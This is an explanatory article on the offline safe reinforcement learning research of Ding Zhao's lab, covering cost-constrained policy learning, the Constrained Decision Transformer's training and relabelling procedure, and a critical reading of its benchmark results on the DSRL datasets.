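# Ding Zhao's offline safe reinforcement learning and the Constrained Decision Transformer

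## Learning a safe policy from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and an episode is one run from start to finish. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent incurs at any step where it breaks a safety rule. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average total cost per episode under a limit. Offline safe reinforcement learning has the same goal, but the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the world until training is over.

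Ding Zhao is an associate professor of mechanical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, where he directs the Safe AI Lab. The lab works on self-driving cars, assistant robots and surgical robots. Zhao was a visiting researcher with Google DeepMind's robotics team from 2022 to 2023, according to his biography on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems. Several of the papers below have co-authors there.

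In the abstract of his National Science Foundation grant, Zhao argues that autonomous vehicles and similar systems need an extremely low failure rate, so tests under natural conditions turn up very few failures to study. Zhao (2024) connected these rare events to safe reinforcement learning in a talk at Berkeley, *Trustworthy autonomous Vehicles at a Large Scale, Safety, Generalization, and Social Good*. He and ten co-authors make the case for learning safety offline in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They point out that ordinary safe reinforcement learning adjusts the weight on cost according to how risky the current policy is, which requires running the risky policy. In driving, they write, "the exploration of unknown actions on real roads is unfeasible", and recorded data remove the need for it. This makes the training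 safe, but the finished policy may not be, because it first drives on a real road when it is deployed.

The group first worked on online safe reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by interacting with its environment. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CVPO; Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) aimed to make that training more stable. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (CDT; Liu, Guo and colleagues), posted in February 2023, introduced a policy that learns from recordings and takes the cost limit as an input. Zuxin Liu posted the first version of the datasets paper that June. *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2023) then applied the approach to simulated traffic that differs from the traffic in the recordings.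 Later, *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues) reshaped the dataset to suit the desired safe behaviour.

### A limit on an average

A trajectory, written τ, is the record of one episode: its states, actions, rewards and costs, step by step. Let R(τ) be the sum of its rewards, C(τ) the sum of its costs, and κ the cost limit. The problem is to find the policy π that

maximises E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ,

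where E stands for the average over the episodes that π produces. Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process. In the offline version the learner has only a set of trajectories, which came from policies it knows nothing about, and it cannot run π to find out what π does.

In the driving simulator that Lin and colleagues use, for example, a car earns reward for moving forward, for speed and for reaching its destination. It incurs a cost when it hits something, leaves the road or exceeds the speed limit. Collisions and road departures count as yes or no at each step, while the cost of speeding grows with the excess speed. (Many other tasks use only costs of 0 and 1.) These costs are weighted and combined into a single number. The formula doesn't set the weights, so whoever chooses them also decides how much speeding is as bad as a crash.

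The limit also applies only to the average cost, so individual drives can exceed it. If κ is 10 and a policy makes nine drives that cost 5 each and a tenth that costs 55, the average is 10 and the policy satisfies the constraint, even though one drive cost more than five times the limit. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) calls limits of this kind soft constraints and rejects them for safety-critical uses. It instead uses a hard constraint of zero violations, which is difficult to learn offline because the policy must be safe, earn high rewards and stay close to the data. Liu and colleagues list achieving zero violations among the remaining difficulties for CDT.

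### Why penalties work badly offline

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is a Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty. It introduces a number λ ≥ 0, the price of a unit of cost, and looks for

min over λ, max over π, of E[R(τ)] − λ(E[C(τ)] − κ).

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it estimates the current policy's average episode cost and raises λ if the estimate is above the limit κ, or lowers it if the estimate is below. Then it adjusts the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost. Ideally, λ settles at a value that keeps the average cost at κ.

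This is difficult even when the agent can practise. Liu and colleagues explain in the CVPO paper that, for any given policy, the λ that minimises this expression is infinite if the policy is over the limit and zero if it is under, so the outcome depends heavily on how fast the algorithm changes λ. The policy's objective also shifts every time λ does. The method also needs accurate estimates of the current policy's cost. An online algorithm can get these by running the policy and adding up the costs, but an offline one has only the recorded costs of other policies.

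An error in the estimated cost does damage that the same error in the estimated reward would not. If the learner overrates the reward of every policy by 5, the best policy still ranks first. Adding a constant to every cost also preserves the ranking, but the algorithm compares costs with a fixed limit, κ, as well as with each other. If κ is 10 and the cost estimates are 3 too low, the learner will accept a policy whose true cost is 13. If they are 3 too high, it will push the true cost down to 7 and give up reward unnecessarily. If they are 12 too high, no policy can appear to meet the limit, so λ grows without bound and the agent learns to avoid cost no matter how much reward it loses. Liu and colleagues make the general point in the CDT paper that a small negative bias leads to unsafe behaviour and a positive one to overly cautious behaviour.

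The argument is clearest when the bias is constant. Real errors vary between actions and tend to be largest for actions missing from the recordings, so they also distort the ranking of actions by reward. Cost estimation has the same problem, and its errors also affect the comparison with κ.

Liu and colleagues added Lagrangian penalties to BCQ and BEAR, two established offline methods that keep the learned policy near the recorded behaviour, and tried them on recorded data from five simulated tasks with the cost limit κ set to 10. In the Run tasks, a robot (a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant") earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs cost for crossing them or going too fast. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that is partly outside the safe region. The paper reports normalised cost, which is the measured episode cost divided by the limit, so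 any value above 1 breaks the limit. BCQ with a penalty broke the limit on all five tasks and averaged 2.67. BEAR with a penalty broke it on three tasks, with normalised costs between 1.66 and 2.24, but was too cautious on Drone-Run. There it incurred no cost and earned a normalised reward of 19, on a scale where 0 is the worst trajectory in the data and 100 the best. Copying the safe trajectories earned about 33 on that task, also at zero cost.

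CPQ, which other researchers had designed for the offline safe setting, varied even more, from a normalised cost of 0 on Car-Circle to 9.67 on Drone-Circle. Biased cost estimates would be expected to produce scores like these, but the scores do not prove that bias was the cause. Liu and colleagues call the difficulty of estimating cost one reason among others. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still addresses the same pattern, in which policies turn out either unsafe or too cautious in situations outside the data.

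Lagrangian methods also require the user to choose the cost limit κ before training and keep it fixed, because λ depends on the gap between the cost and the limit and may become unstable if the limit changes. Anyone who later wants a stricter or looser policy has to train a new one. This is inconvenient because a stricter limit usually reduces reward, and the right compromise may not be clear until the robot is in use. CDT is meant to avoid retraining by learning a single policy that works for any limit between the lowest and highest episode costs in the data.

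### Reading the difficulty off the data

The problem's difficulty depends a good deal on which trajectories the dataset contains. A cost-reward plot shows each trajectory as a point, with its total cost on the horizontal axis and its total reward on the vertical axis. If the points rise to the right, the trajectories with the most reward also broke the safety rules most.

Liu and colleagues describe the shape of the plot with three functions adapted from work on problems with several objectives. The Pareto frontier, PF(κ), is the highest reward among trajectories with a cost of κ or less. The inverse Pareto frontier, IPF(κ), is the highest reward among those with a cost of κ or more. The reward frontier, RF(κ), is the highest reward among those with a cost of exactly κ, so it exists only at costs that occur in the data. PF never falls as κ rises, because a looser limit only adds trajectories.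 Under a cost limit of κ, a good policy should achieve a reward of at least PF(κ), since a trajectory in the data already does so within that limit.

The difference between the first two is the quantity they call ε:

ε = PF(κ) − IPF(κ).

A dataset is then "ε-reducible" at the limit κ. The name comes from the idea that the safe problem reduces to ordinary reward maximisation when ε is large.

A dataset might contain three trajectories. A has reward 60 and cost 5, B has reward 80 and cost 10, and C has reward 95 and cost 30.

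| Cost limit κ | PF(κ) | IPF(κ) | RF(κ) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 (A) | 95 (C) | 60 | −35 |
| 10 | 80 (B) | 95 (C) | 80 | −15 |
| 20 | 80 (B) | 95 (C) | none | −15 |
| 30 | 95 (C) | 95 (C) | 95 | 0 |

At κ = 10, the best trajectory within the limit is B, but a learner that looks only at reward will imitate C and incur three times the permitted cost. The negative ε indicates this risk. At κ = 30, imitating C is safe because its cost is within the limit. If C's reward were 70 and κ were 12, ε would be positive, because the best safe trajectory would still earn 80 and the best unsafe one only 70. A learner that ignores cost would then imitate B.

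Liu and colleagues conjecture from this that, within one task, a smaller ε means a harder problem. To test this, they made reduced copies of the Ant-Run and Drone-Run recordings, leaving out the trajectories that exceeded the cost limit and earned more reward than those at the limit. This raised ε, as a fraction of the highest reward in the data, from −0.040 to 0.189 for Ant-Run and from −0.281 to 0.102 for Drone-Run. They then trained three ordinary offline methods that ignore cost on both versions of the data: BCQ, BEAR and the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the recorded action from what came before and the reward still to come. The averages over the two tasks were as follows.

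| Method | Normalised cost, full data | Normalised cost, reduced data | Normalised reward, full data | Normalised reward, reduced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 3.58 | 0.97 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| BCQ | 4.2 | 0.85 | 79.0 | 62.5 |
| BEAR | 1.08 | 0.28 | 66.6 | 58.7 |

All three averages fell below 1 even though the training included no constraint. The Decision Transformer's average reward did not drop, though its reward fell on Ant-Run and rose on Drone-Run. There were still two small violations on the reduced data, by BCQ on Ant-Run (1.19) and by the Decision Transformer on Drone-Run (1.03).

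The test was likely to succeed, because the researchers raised ε by deleting the trajectories that a reward-maximiser would copy. They also compared only two values of ε per task, so the result supports a broad contrast between easy and hard data better than it supports a steady relation between ε and difficulty. BEAR was already safe on the full Drone-Run data, even though ε was at its lowest there, with a normalised cost of 0.48 and a mediocre reward. A method that does not learn to earn much reward may never reach the unsafe part of the plot. Deleting trajectories also does not avoid the fixed limit, because one needs to know κ to decide which trajectories to delete.

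The conjecture also assumes that a learner cannot do much better than the best trajectories in its training data. That is often reasonable, but on Car-Run a Decision Transformer with a cost input earned slightly more than the highest reward in the data, while incurring nearly twelve times the permitted cost.

Liu and colleagues add two limitations. Values of ε are comparable only within a single task, so a lower ε for driving than for walking does not mean that driving is the harder problem. The measure can also mislead when the data are noisy or the task is highly random. For example, a poor policy that happens to start in an easy spot might produce a trajectory, D, with reward 98 and cost 4. Adding D to the three original trajectories raises PF at κ = 10 from 80 to 98 and ε from −15 to +3, which makes a hard problem look easy. The frontiers are built from single episodes, whereas the constraint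 is on average cost, and a policy that imitates D may match D's cost only when it also starts in an easy spot.

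## How to train and run a Constrained Decision Transformer

CDT imitates the recordings without estimating a policy's cost. Two of its inputs, the target reward and target cost for the rest of the episode, determine which recordings it imitates. The idea comes from the Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for offline problems without a safety limit.

A transformer is a neural network that predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models apply it to words, and the Decision Transformer applies it to episodes. Before training, the researcher computes the reward-to-go at every step t of every recorded episode, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

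R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T.

An episode with rewards of 1, 0 and 3, for example, has rewards-to-go of 4, 3 and 3. The network receives the rewards-to-go, states and actions of the last K steps, where K is the context length, and learns to predict the next recorded action. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

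The training data include good and bad episodes, and the reward-to-go helps the network distinguish them. After training, the user enters a high reward-to-go, and the network predicts the kind of action that preceded high rewards in the data.

### What CDT adds

CDT's first addition is the cost-to-go, C_t, which sums the remaining costs just as the reward-to-go sums the remaining rewards. Setting the reward-to-go to 80 and the cost-to-go to 10 gives the policy a target of 80 more reward and at most 10 more cost. With a context length of 10, the network receives up to 39 items: ten rewards-to-go, ten costs-to-go, ten states and the nine actions between them.

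The second change is to the output. A Decision Transformer predicts a single action, whereas CDT predicts a Gaussian distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and draws its action at random from that. Training minimises

−log π(a | o) − λH,

where a is the recorded action, o stands for the inputs, π(a | o) is the probability density that the network gives to the recorded action, and H is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its spread. Here λ is just a weight on entropy and has nothing to do with the price of cost in a Lagrangian method.

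For a one-dimensional action, the first term equals (a − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ, plus a constant. The squared error counts for less where σ is large, and log σ keeps the network from predicting a large σ everywhere. If the average squared error in some situation is v, the variance that minimizes the loss is v without the entropy term and v/(1 − λ) with it, so a λ of 0.1 widens the variance by about 11 per cent. Liu and colleagues include the entropy term to discourage overfitting.

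### Relabelling impossible requests

The third change is to the training data, because a user can ask for a combination of reward and cost that no recording achieves. In the earlier example, trajectory A had reward 60 and cost 5, B had 80 and 10, and C had 95 and 30. If the user requests a reward of 90 at a cost of 10, B meets the cost but not the reward, and C meets the reward but not the cost. The recordings don't indicate whether the network should miss the reward target or the cost target.

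CDT settles this by adding altered copies of safe trajectories to the dataset before training:

1. Pick a cost κ at random between the lowest and highest episode costs in the data.
2. Pick a reward ρ at random between RF(κ), the highest recorded reward at exactly that cost, and a maximum that the user sets.
3. Find the trajectory with the highest reward among those that cost κ or less.
4. Copy its states and actions unchanged. Add ρ minus its total reward to every reward-to-go, and κ minus its total cost to every cost-to-go.
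5. Add the copy to the dataset, and repeat as many times as the user chooses.

For a request of 90 at cost 10, step 3 finds B. Step 4 adds 10 to each reward-to-go in the copy and leaves the costs-to-go unchanged. For 90 at cost 20, step 3 finds B again, and step 4 adds 10 to both the rewards-to-go and the costs-to-go. In each case the network is trained on B's actions following a request for 90, so it learns to keep within the requested cost and fall short on the reward. The added amount stays constant through the episode because, in use, a policy that is asked for 90 and behaves like B always has 10 more reward outstanding than B had at that point.

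The paper leaves a gap in step 2 that any implementation has to fill. RF has a value only at costs of 5, 10 and 30, and a random number between 5 and 30 will almost never be exactly one of these. The code could draw only from recorded costs or fit a curve through the frontier.

RF can also fall as cost rises, as it does in some of the datasets Liu and colleagues plot. Suppose a fourth trajectory has reward 70 and cost 12. RF(12) is then 70, although B earns 80 at a lower cost. Step 2 might pick a reward of 75, which B already exceeds, and step 4 would then subtract 5 from B's rewards-to-go. This probably does little harm, but it wastes a copy on a request whose reward and cost targets didn't conflict. Using PF, the highest reward at a cost of κ or less, would avoid both problems, since PF has a value at every limit in the range.

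### Running the trained policy

To run a CDT, the user sets a target reward and a target cost, say 80 and 10, and the policy then repeats a short loop:

1. The network reads the last K steps, including the current state and targets, and produces a distribution for the next action.
2. The agent draws an action from it and carries it out.
3. The environment returns a new state, a reward and a cost.
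4. The program subtracts the reward from the target reward and the cost from the target cost, and adds the results to the sequence.

If the first action earns 0.5 and breaks no rule, the targets become 79.5 and 10. If the second earns 0.4 and incurs a cost of 1, they become 79.1 and 9. These updates require the agent to measure reward and cost immediately at every step, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. A simulator provides both numbers automatically, but a real car would need sensors that detect each violation as it happens.

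The loop doesn't stop the agent when the remaining cost reaches 0. At that point, the network should imitate the parts of recordings that incurred no further cost. If the agent breaks another rule, the published procedure sets the remaining cost to −1. The network is never trained on a negative remaining cost, because recorded costs are never negative and relabelling never makes a cost-to-go negative. Once the agent exceeds its limit, the network is therefore extrapolating. Holding the value at 0 would keep the input within the training range, so it's worth checking whether an implementation does this before relying on it.

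The loop also relies on the environment behaving as it did in the recordings. *Safe-CDT* (2026) proposes adjusting the targets during deployment, on the grounds that fixed targets become brittle when the dynamics change.

### Settings and software

Liu and colleagues used the same small network for every task. It has 3 layers, 8 attention heads (parallel units that weigh earlier items in the sequence) and an embedding dimension of 128, meaning each item is represented by a vector of 128 numbers. They trained it for 100,000 gradient steps, adjusting the weights at each step using 2,048 sequences.

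The CDT paper gives a context length of 10, but the table of settings in the later datasets paper by Liu and co-authors gives 300. Episodes in the first five tasks last between 100 and 300 steps, so a context of 300 covers the whole episode, while a context of 10 covers only the most recent steps. Even with the shorter context, the remaining targets still reflect how much reward and cost the episode has used up.

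The group's package OSRL includes CDT and competing methods. It uses DSRL for datasets and simulated environments and FSRL for logging. CDT also needs OApackage, which the user installs separately. Each method has a training script, an evaluation script and a file of default settings. Training saves the settings it used to a file, including the network's context length. The evaluation script loads the trained network, runs a chosen number of episodes and prints the average normalised reward and cost.

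OSRL's design follows CORL, an earlier library of offline methods whose Decision Transformer scales rewards down before training. A user who scales rewards this way also has to scale the target reward, and every reward the loop subtracts from it, by the same factor. Otherwise the network receives target values far outside its training range.

### The first experiment

Liu and colleagues tested CDT on the five Run and Circle tasks with κ set to 10. The recordings came from training an online safe method while gradually raising its cost limit to 80, so the data covered a wide range of costs. They trained each policy with three random seeds and ran each trained policy for 20 episodes. The table gives normalised cost (the limit is 1) and average normalised reward.

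| Method | Ant-Run | Car-Circle | Car-Run | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 82.99 |
| BC-Safe (copies safe trajectories) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.04 |
| Decision Transformer with cost-to-go | 1.32 | 2.14 | 11.83 | 2.38 | 4.43 | 4.42 | 86.37 |
| CDT without relabelling | 1.53 | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 84.97 |
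| CDT with deterministic actions | 1.42 | 1.43 | 17.53 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 4.55 | 86.02 |
| CDT without entropy | 0.64 | 1.07 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 82.48 |

Adding a cost input to a Decision Transformer was not enough, since that version exceeded the cost limit on every task. CDT stayed within the limit on all five tasks and earned more reward than BC-Safe on each. Over half of CDT's average lead over BC-Safe comes from Drone-Run, where it scored 63.64 and BC-Safe scored 32.73.

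The last three rows are ablations, each with one component removed to show what it contributes. On average, random actions appear to matter far more than relabelling, almost entirely because of Car-Run. On the other four tasks, the average cost is 1.30 with deterministic actions and 1.45 without relabelling, so relabelling matters slightly more. Entropy makes little difference on average, although without it CDT slightly exceeds the limit on Car-Circle.

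Liu and colleagues conclude from the comparison with BC-Safe that CDT "performs effective RL rather than copying data". This evidence is weaker than it looks because BC-Safe copies every safe trajectory, including mediocre ones, so a method could beat it just by copying the better ones. In a closer comparison, they also tried copying only trajectories with costs near the limit. That policy had an average reward of 79.47, not far below CDT, but its average cost was 1.14 and it far exceeded the limit on Drone-Run.

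A harder test is whether CDT beats PF(10), the reward of the best safe trajectory in the data. Liu and colleagues don't report PF(10) directly, but one can estimate it from their ε value for each dataset, which measures how far the best safe reward falls below the best reward overall. The comparison below assumes that the worst trajectory in each dataset earned a reward close to zero.

| Task | Best safe trajectory (estimate) | CDT |
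|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 96.0 | 89.8 |
| Car-Circle | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| Car-Run | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| Drone-Run | 71.9 | 63.6 |

On this estimate, CDT comes close to the best safe recording every time but never passes it. If the worst trajectories earned substantially more than nothing, the gaps would shrink and could reverse. Some shortfall is also natural, because PF(10) is the best episode and CDT's score is an average over 60. Still, the numbers fit better with CDT selecting well from the data than improving on it. Wang and Zhou (2025) make the same criticism in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints*, writing that CDT often lacks "stitching", the ability to combine parts of different trajectories into a policy better than any in the dataset.

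### Why random actions might be safer

A policy becomes safer when it picks its actions partly by chance. Liu and colleagues conjecture that randomness limits the damage when the network is wrong about actions missing from the data. In their example, three actions have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10. The data contain only the first two actions, which are both safe, and the second has the higher reward, so the learner infers that the third has the highest reward and, wrongly, that it is safe. A deterministic policy picks the third every time and has an expected cost of 10. A random policy that picks each action in proportion to its reward chooses the third half the time, so its expected cost is 5.

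The example works only if the learner misjudges the third action. If the learner recognised the danger, a deterministic policy would always pick the second action and incur no cost, while any chance of picking the third would add expected cost. Randomness therefore helps only when the learner's preferred action is worse than the alternatives. The example also assumes a distribution that favours the random policy. CDT's Gaussian puts most of its probability near the mean, so if the mean is a dangerous action, most draws will be close to it.

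The Car-Run result gives the conjecture some support. With deterministic actions, CDT's average reward was 101.52, higher than that of any trajectory in the data, and its cost was about 175 in a 200-step episode. A policy with a higher reward than any recorded trajectory has departed from the recorded behaviour, as the conjecture describes. The improvement in reward was very small, since ordinary CDT reached 99.0 within the cost limit.

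Another possible explanation is that the Gaussian helps during training, when it makes errors count for less where the recorded actions vary widely. A deterministic policy has no σ, so the ablation removes this weighting as well as the randomness. To separate the two, one could train the Gaussian version and then always take its mean action. If that policy stayed safe, the benefit would come from the training rather than the random draws.

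### Lucky trajectories

Relabelling copies the best safe trajectories many times, so trajectories that did well by luck can distort training. If the dataset included the lucky trajectory D from the earlier example, with reward 98 and cost 4, step 3 would select it for every request, and the network would learn from many copies of a poor policy's actions.

Liu and colleagues use two techniques against this. Sampling-based association draws the trajectory to copy from the region of the cost-reward plot around the best safe trajectory, instead of always copying the best one. Nearer trajectories are more likely to be drawn, so some of the copies that would have been of a lone outlier are of its neighbours instead. A density filter divides the plot into a grid and deletes trajectories from cells that contain very few.

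In one test, the researchers altered between 0.1 and 2 per cent of the high-cost trajectories in the Drone-Run data so that they appeared to have high reward and low cost. CDT's normalised cost on the clean data was 0.58.

| Share of outliers | Cost with sampling-based association | Cost with density filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.4% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1.5% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
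| 2% | 0.86 | 1.32 |

CDT with the density filter exceeded the cost limit with 2 per cent outliers, while every other combination stayed within it. The reason isn't obvious. The researchers' plot of the 2 per cent case shows that the filter removed the outliers but also some ordinary trajectories with high cost and low reward. Chance may also have played a part, because the costs move up and down as the share of outliers grows, and sampling-based association did better with 1 per cent outliers than CDT did on clean data. The comparison doesn't include CDT without either technique, so it shows that CDT mostly tolerated the outliers but not how much either technique helped.

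Total reward and cost may not be enough for either filter to distinguish a lucky trajectory from an excellent one. The best safe trajectories are often rare too, so a density filter can delete them by mistake. Liu and colleagues also suggest discarding any trajectory that receives a very large share of the relabelled requests, such as 80 out of 100. In the small dataset of A, B and C, where costs run from 5 to 30, B is the best safe choice for every limit from 10 up to 30. It would receive 80 per cent of the requests, so the rule would discard it even though it is a good trajectory. Their other suggestion is to estimate how likely each recorded change of state is and drop the least likely trajectories, which uses information about what happened during the episode as well as its totals.

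## The FSRL, DSRL and OSRL packages and their users

CDT was first tested on only five tasks, and there were no public datasets with safety costs for comparing it with other methods. In 2023, Liu and colleagues released three software packages to fill this gap. FSRL (Fast Safe Reinforcement Learning) trains the policies that generate data, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) supplies the datasets, and OSRL (Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning) trains and evaluates offline methods on them. The datasets contain over 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators.

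| Simulator | Tasks | What the agent does | Trajectories per task | Highest recorded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, navigation | 16 | A simple robot or car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or circles while avoiding hazards | 895 to 4,407 | 100 to 400 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 5 | A legged or swimming robot moves forward under a speed limit | 1,686 to 2,729 | 200 to 300 |
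| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | A ball, car, drone or ant does the Run and Circle tasks | 651 to 5,728 | 40 to 200 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives on easy, medium or hard roads in light, medium or dense traffic | 1,000 | 50 to 85 |

### Collecting the trajectories

FSRL contains seven online methods, including the group's own CVPO and four Lagrangian methods. As in CDT's first experiment, Liu and colleagues gradually changed the cost limit during training to record a wide range of costs and rewards. They also kept the policies' actions at least slightly random, because a policy that settles on one behaviour too early can't adapt when the limit changes. For the driving tasks, they varied the aggressiveness of a rule-based driver model.

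They then merged the recordings for each task and used a density filter to delete trajectories from crowded regions of the cost-reward plot. (The density filter in the CDT outlier test instead deleted trajectories from nearly empty regions.) Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some deleted trajectories may not have been redundant. Two episodes with the same total reward and cost can contain quite different actions.

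Thinning the crowded regions also gives more weight to rare trajectories, including lucky ones, such as navigation episodes that happen to start with a clear path to the goal. If the filter removes half of the ordinary trajectories but keeps all the lucky ones, the lucky ones' share of the data nearly doubles.

Evenly spread data suit CDT because it relies on recordings with rewards and costs close to those a user requests. Real data would probably be less even. A fleet of cars would mostly record cautious driving, and its owner could not allow more crashes just to collect the missing data.

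### Using and altering the data

DSRL follows the format of D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets without safety costs. The user names a task, and the package downloads the observations, actions, rewards, costs and markers for the end of each episode. The DSRL instructions also describe a function that sets the target cost and another that converts an episode's totals into normalised scores.

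Three optional filters make the data harder to learn from. Each filter always gives the same output for the same settings, so different groups can test on identical datasets.

The simplest filter removes trajectories from the dataset. When Liu and colleagues applied it, most methods incurred higher costs, especially CPQ and BCQ with a Lagrangian penalty, while CDT's costs changed little.

Another filter removes the trajectories in a chosen region of the cost-reward plot. Liu and colleagues used it to remove high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half, which leaves a "tempting" dataset where most of the high rewards come with high costs. This lowers the best safe reward, PF, and so makes ε more negative. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, training on such a dataset usually produced policies with higher costs and higher rewards. Removing high-reward trajectories from the high-cost half tended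 to make the policies safer.

The last filter adds outliers, as in the CDT test, by making some high-cost trajectories look as if they had achieved low cost by luck. Liu and colleagues tried outlier shares of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Several methods performed much worse, including CPQ on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where its reward fell and its cost rose.

### How the scores work

OSRL includes CDT, BC-Safe, the Lagrangian versions of BCQ and BEAR, and CPQ. It also has BC-All, which copies every trajectory, safe or not, and COptiDICE, which reweights the recorded data to favour behaviour that meets the limit. Liu and colleagues scored each method as follows:

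1. Choose three cost limits: 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, or 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators.
2. Train with three random seeds at each limit. CDT needs only one policy per seed, because the user can change its target cost afterwards.
3. Run 20 episodes for each combination of limit and seed, 180 in all.
4. Calculate the normalised cost, and rescale each reward so that 0 is the lowest recorded for the task and 1 the highest.
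5. Average over all the episodes, and call the method safe on that task if its average normalised cost is below 1.

Averaging over the limits can hide a violation. Suppose a policy incurs costs of 17, 14 and 16 at limits of 10, 20 and 40. Its normalised costs are 1.7, 0.7 and 0.4, which average 0.93, so the policy counts as safe even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 70 per cent. A policy that ignores the limit and always incurs a cost of 17 would also pass, with an average of 0.99.

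This probably happened in the published results. BC-All ignores the limit, and its normalised cost on the navigation task PointGoal1 was 0.95. If its actual cost was the same at all three limits, it was about 33, well above the strictest limit of 20. The loosest limit can also be too easy to meet. On Car-Run, the highest cost in the data is 40, so a policy that copies any recorded trajectory meets the limit of 40.

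An average above 1 is ambiguous too, because a policy may have exceeded only the strictest limit. Reporting the three costs separately would solve both problems.

The scores are also probably better than a real user could expect, because Liu and colleagues chose the methods' settings by running trained policies in the simulator. They adjusted each method until it could do the task with no cost limit, then searched for good safety settings at a limit of 40, then adjusted settings specific to each method, such as CDT's number of attention heads. They wanted to measure the methods at their best, and they note that choosing settings without the simulator is an unsolved problem. Someone with only recordings would have to estimate each candidate policy's cost from the data, which CDT's training was designed to avoid. CDT probably gained less from this tuning than some of its competitors, because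 it used the same settings for every task.

### The 2024 results

The published version of the benchmark, from July 2024, compares seven methods on all 38 tasks. The table gives the averages for CDT and BC-Safe, and the number of tasks on which each had an average normalised cost below 1.

| Simulator | CDT reward | CDT cost | CDT within limit | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost | BC-Safe within limit |
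|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.54 | 1.06 | 9 of 21 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 17 of 21 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.68 | 1.04 | 5 of 8 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 6 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7 of 9 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 8 of 9 |
| All tasks | | | 21 of 38 | | | 31 of 38 |

Liu and colleagues write that CDT "generally yields higher rewards while maintaining safety", apart from difficulties on complex, highly random tasks. They are right about reward, since CDT earned more than BC-Safe on 35 of the 38 tasks. But it exceeded the limit on 17 of those 35, so it both earned more and stayed within the limit on only 18 of the 38 tasks. BC-Safe stayed within the limit on 13 tasks where CDT did not, while CDT did so on only three where BC-Safe did not.

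A method must earn reward as well as stay within the limit. CPQ stayed within it on all nine driving tasks, but its average reward on them was −0.06, worse than the lowest recorded. When both CDT and BC-Safe were within the limit, CDT usually earned more, and sometimes much more, as on Drone-Run, where it scored 0.63 and BC-Safe scored 0.28.

Randomness explains some of CDT's violations. The Goal, Button and Push tasks start from random layouts, so their data can include lucky trajectories whose low costs are hard to repeat. CDT exceeded the cost limit on all eight Goal and Button tasks, with normalised costs between 1.12 and 1.68. It stayed within the limit on all five velocity tasks, where chance matters much less.

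The explanation doesn't fit every task. CDT stayed within the limit on three of the four Push tasks, which are also random, and exceeded it on three of the four Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues observe that many methods fail on those Circle tasks but succeed on nearly identical ones in Bullet-Safety-Gym, and suggest that longer episodes with shorter time steps make the task harder. CDT's results are consistent with this, since its highest cost in Bullet-Safety-Gym, 1.78, was on Ant-Circle, which has the longest episodes there.

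### How other researchers use the packages

As of October 2026, the Python Package Index listed only one release of DSRL, version 0.1.0. Liu and colleagues had planned to keep the datasets up to date and add more, but the package still offers the original 38. A fixed collection makes it easier to compare new results with old ones. Anyone may reuse and modify the data with attribution, and the code is open source under a permissive licence.

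Most recent work uses DSRL to test new methods. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a policy to minimise cost, then train the same network further to increase reward, with a penalty for cost. The policy met the cost limit on all 12 tasks in their main comparison (the five velocity tasks and seven of the eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym). They also used the separate crash and speeding costs in one of the driving datasets to train policies that prioritise one kind of safety over the other.

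LexiSafe's main comparison leaves out CDT and the 16 navigation tasks, where CDT had the most trouble. Several of the scores it does include match the 2024 table, so it is reasonable to add CDT's scores from there. On the velocity tasks, CDT always stayed within the limit and averaged a reward of 0.81, slightly above LexiSafe's 0.79. On the seven Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, CDT earned 0.68 to LexiSafe's 0.61 but broke the limit on three. LexiSafe therefore looks safer than CDT on these 12 tasks but doesn't earn more reward.

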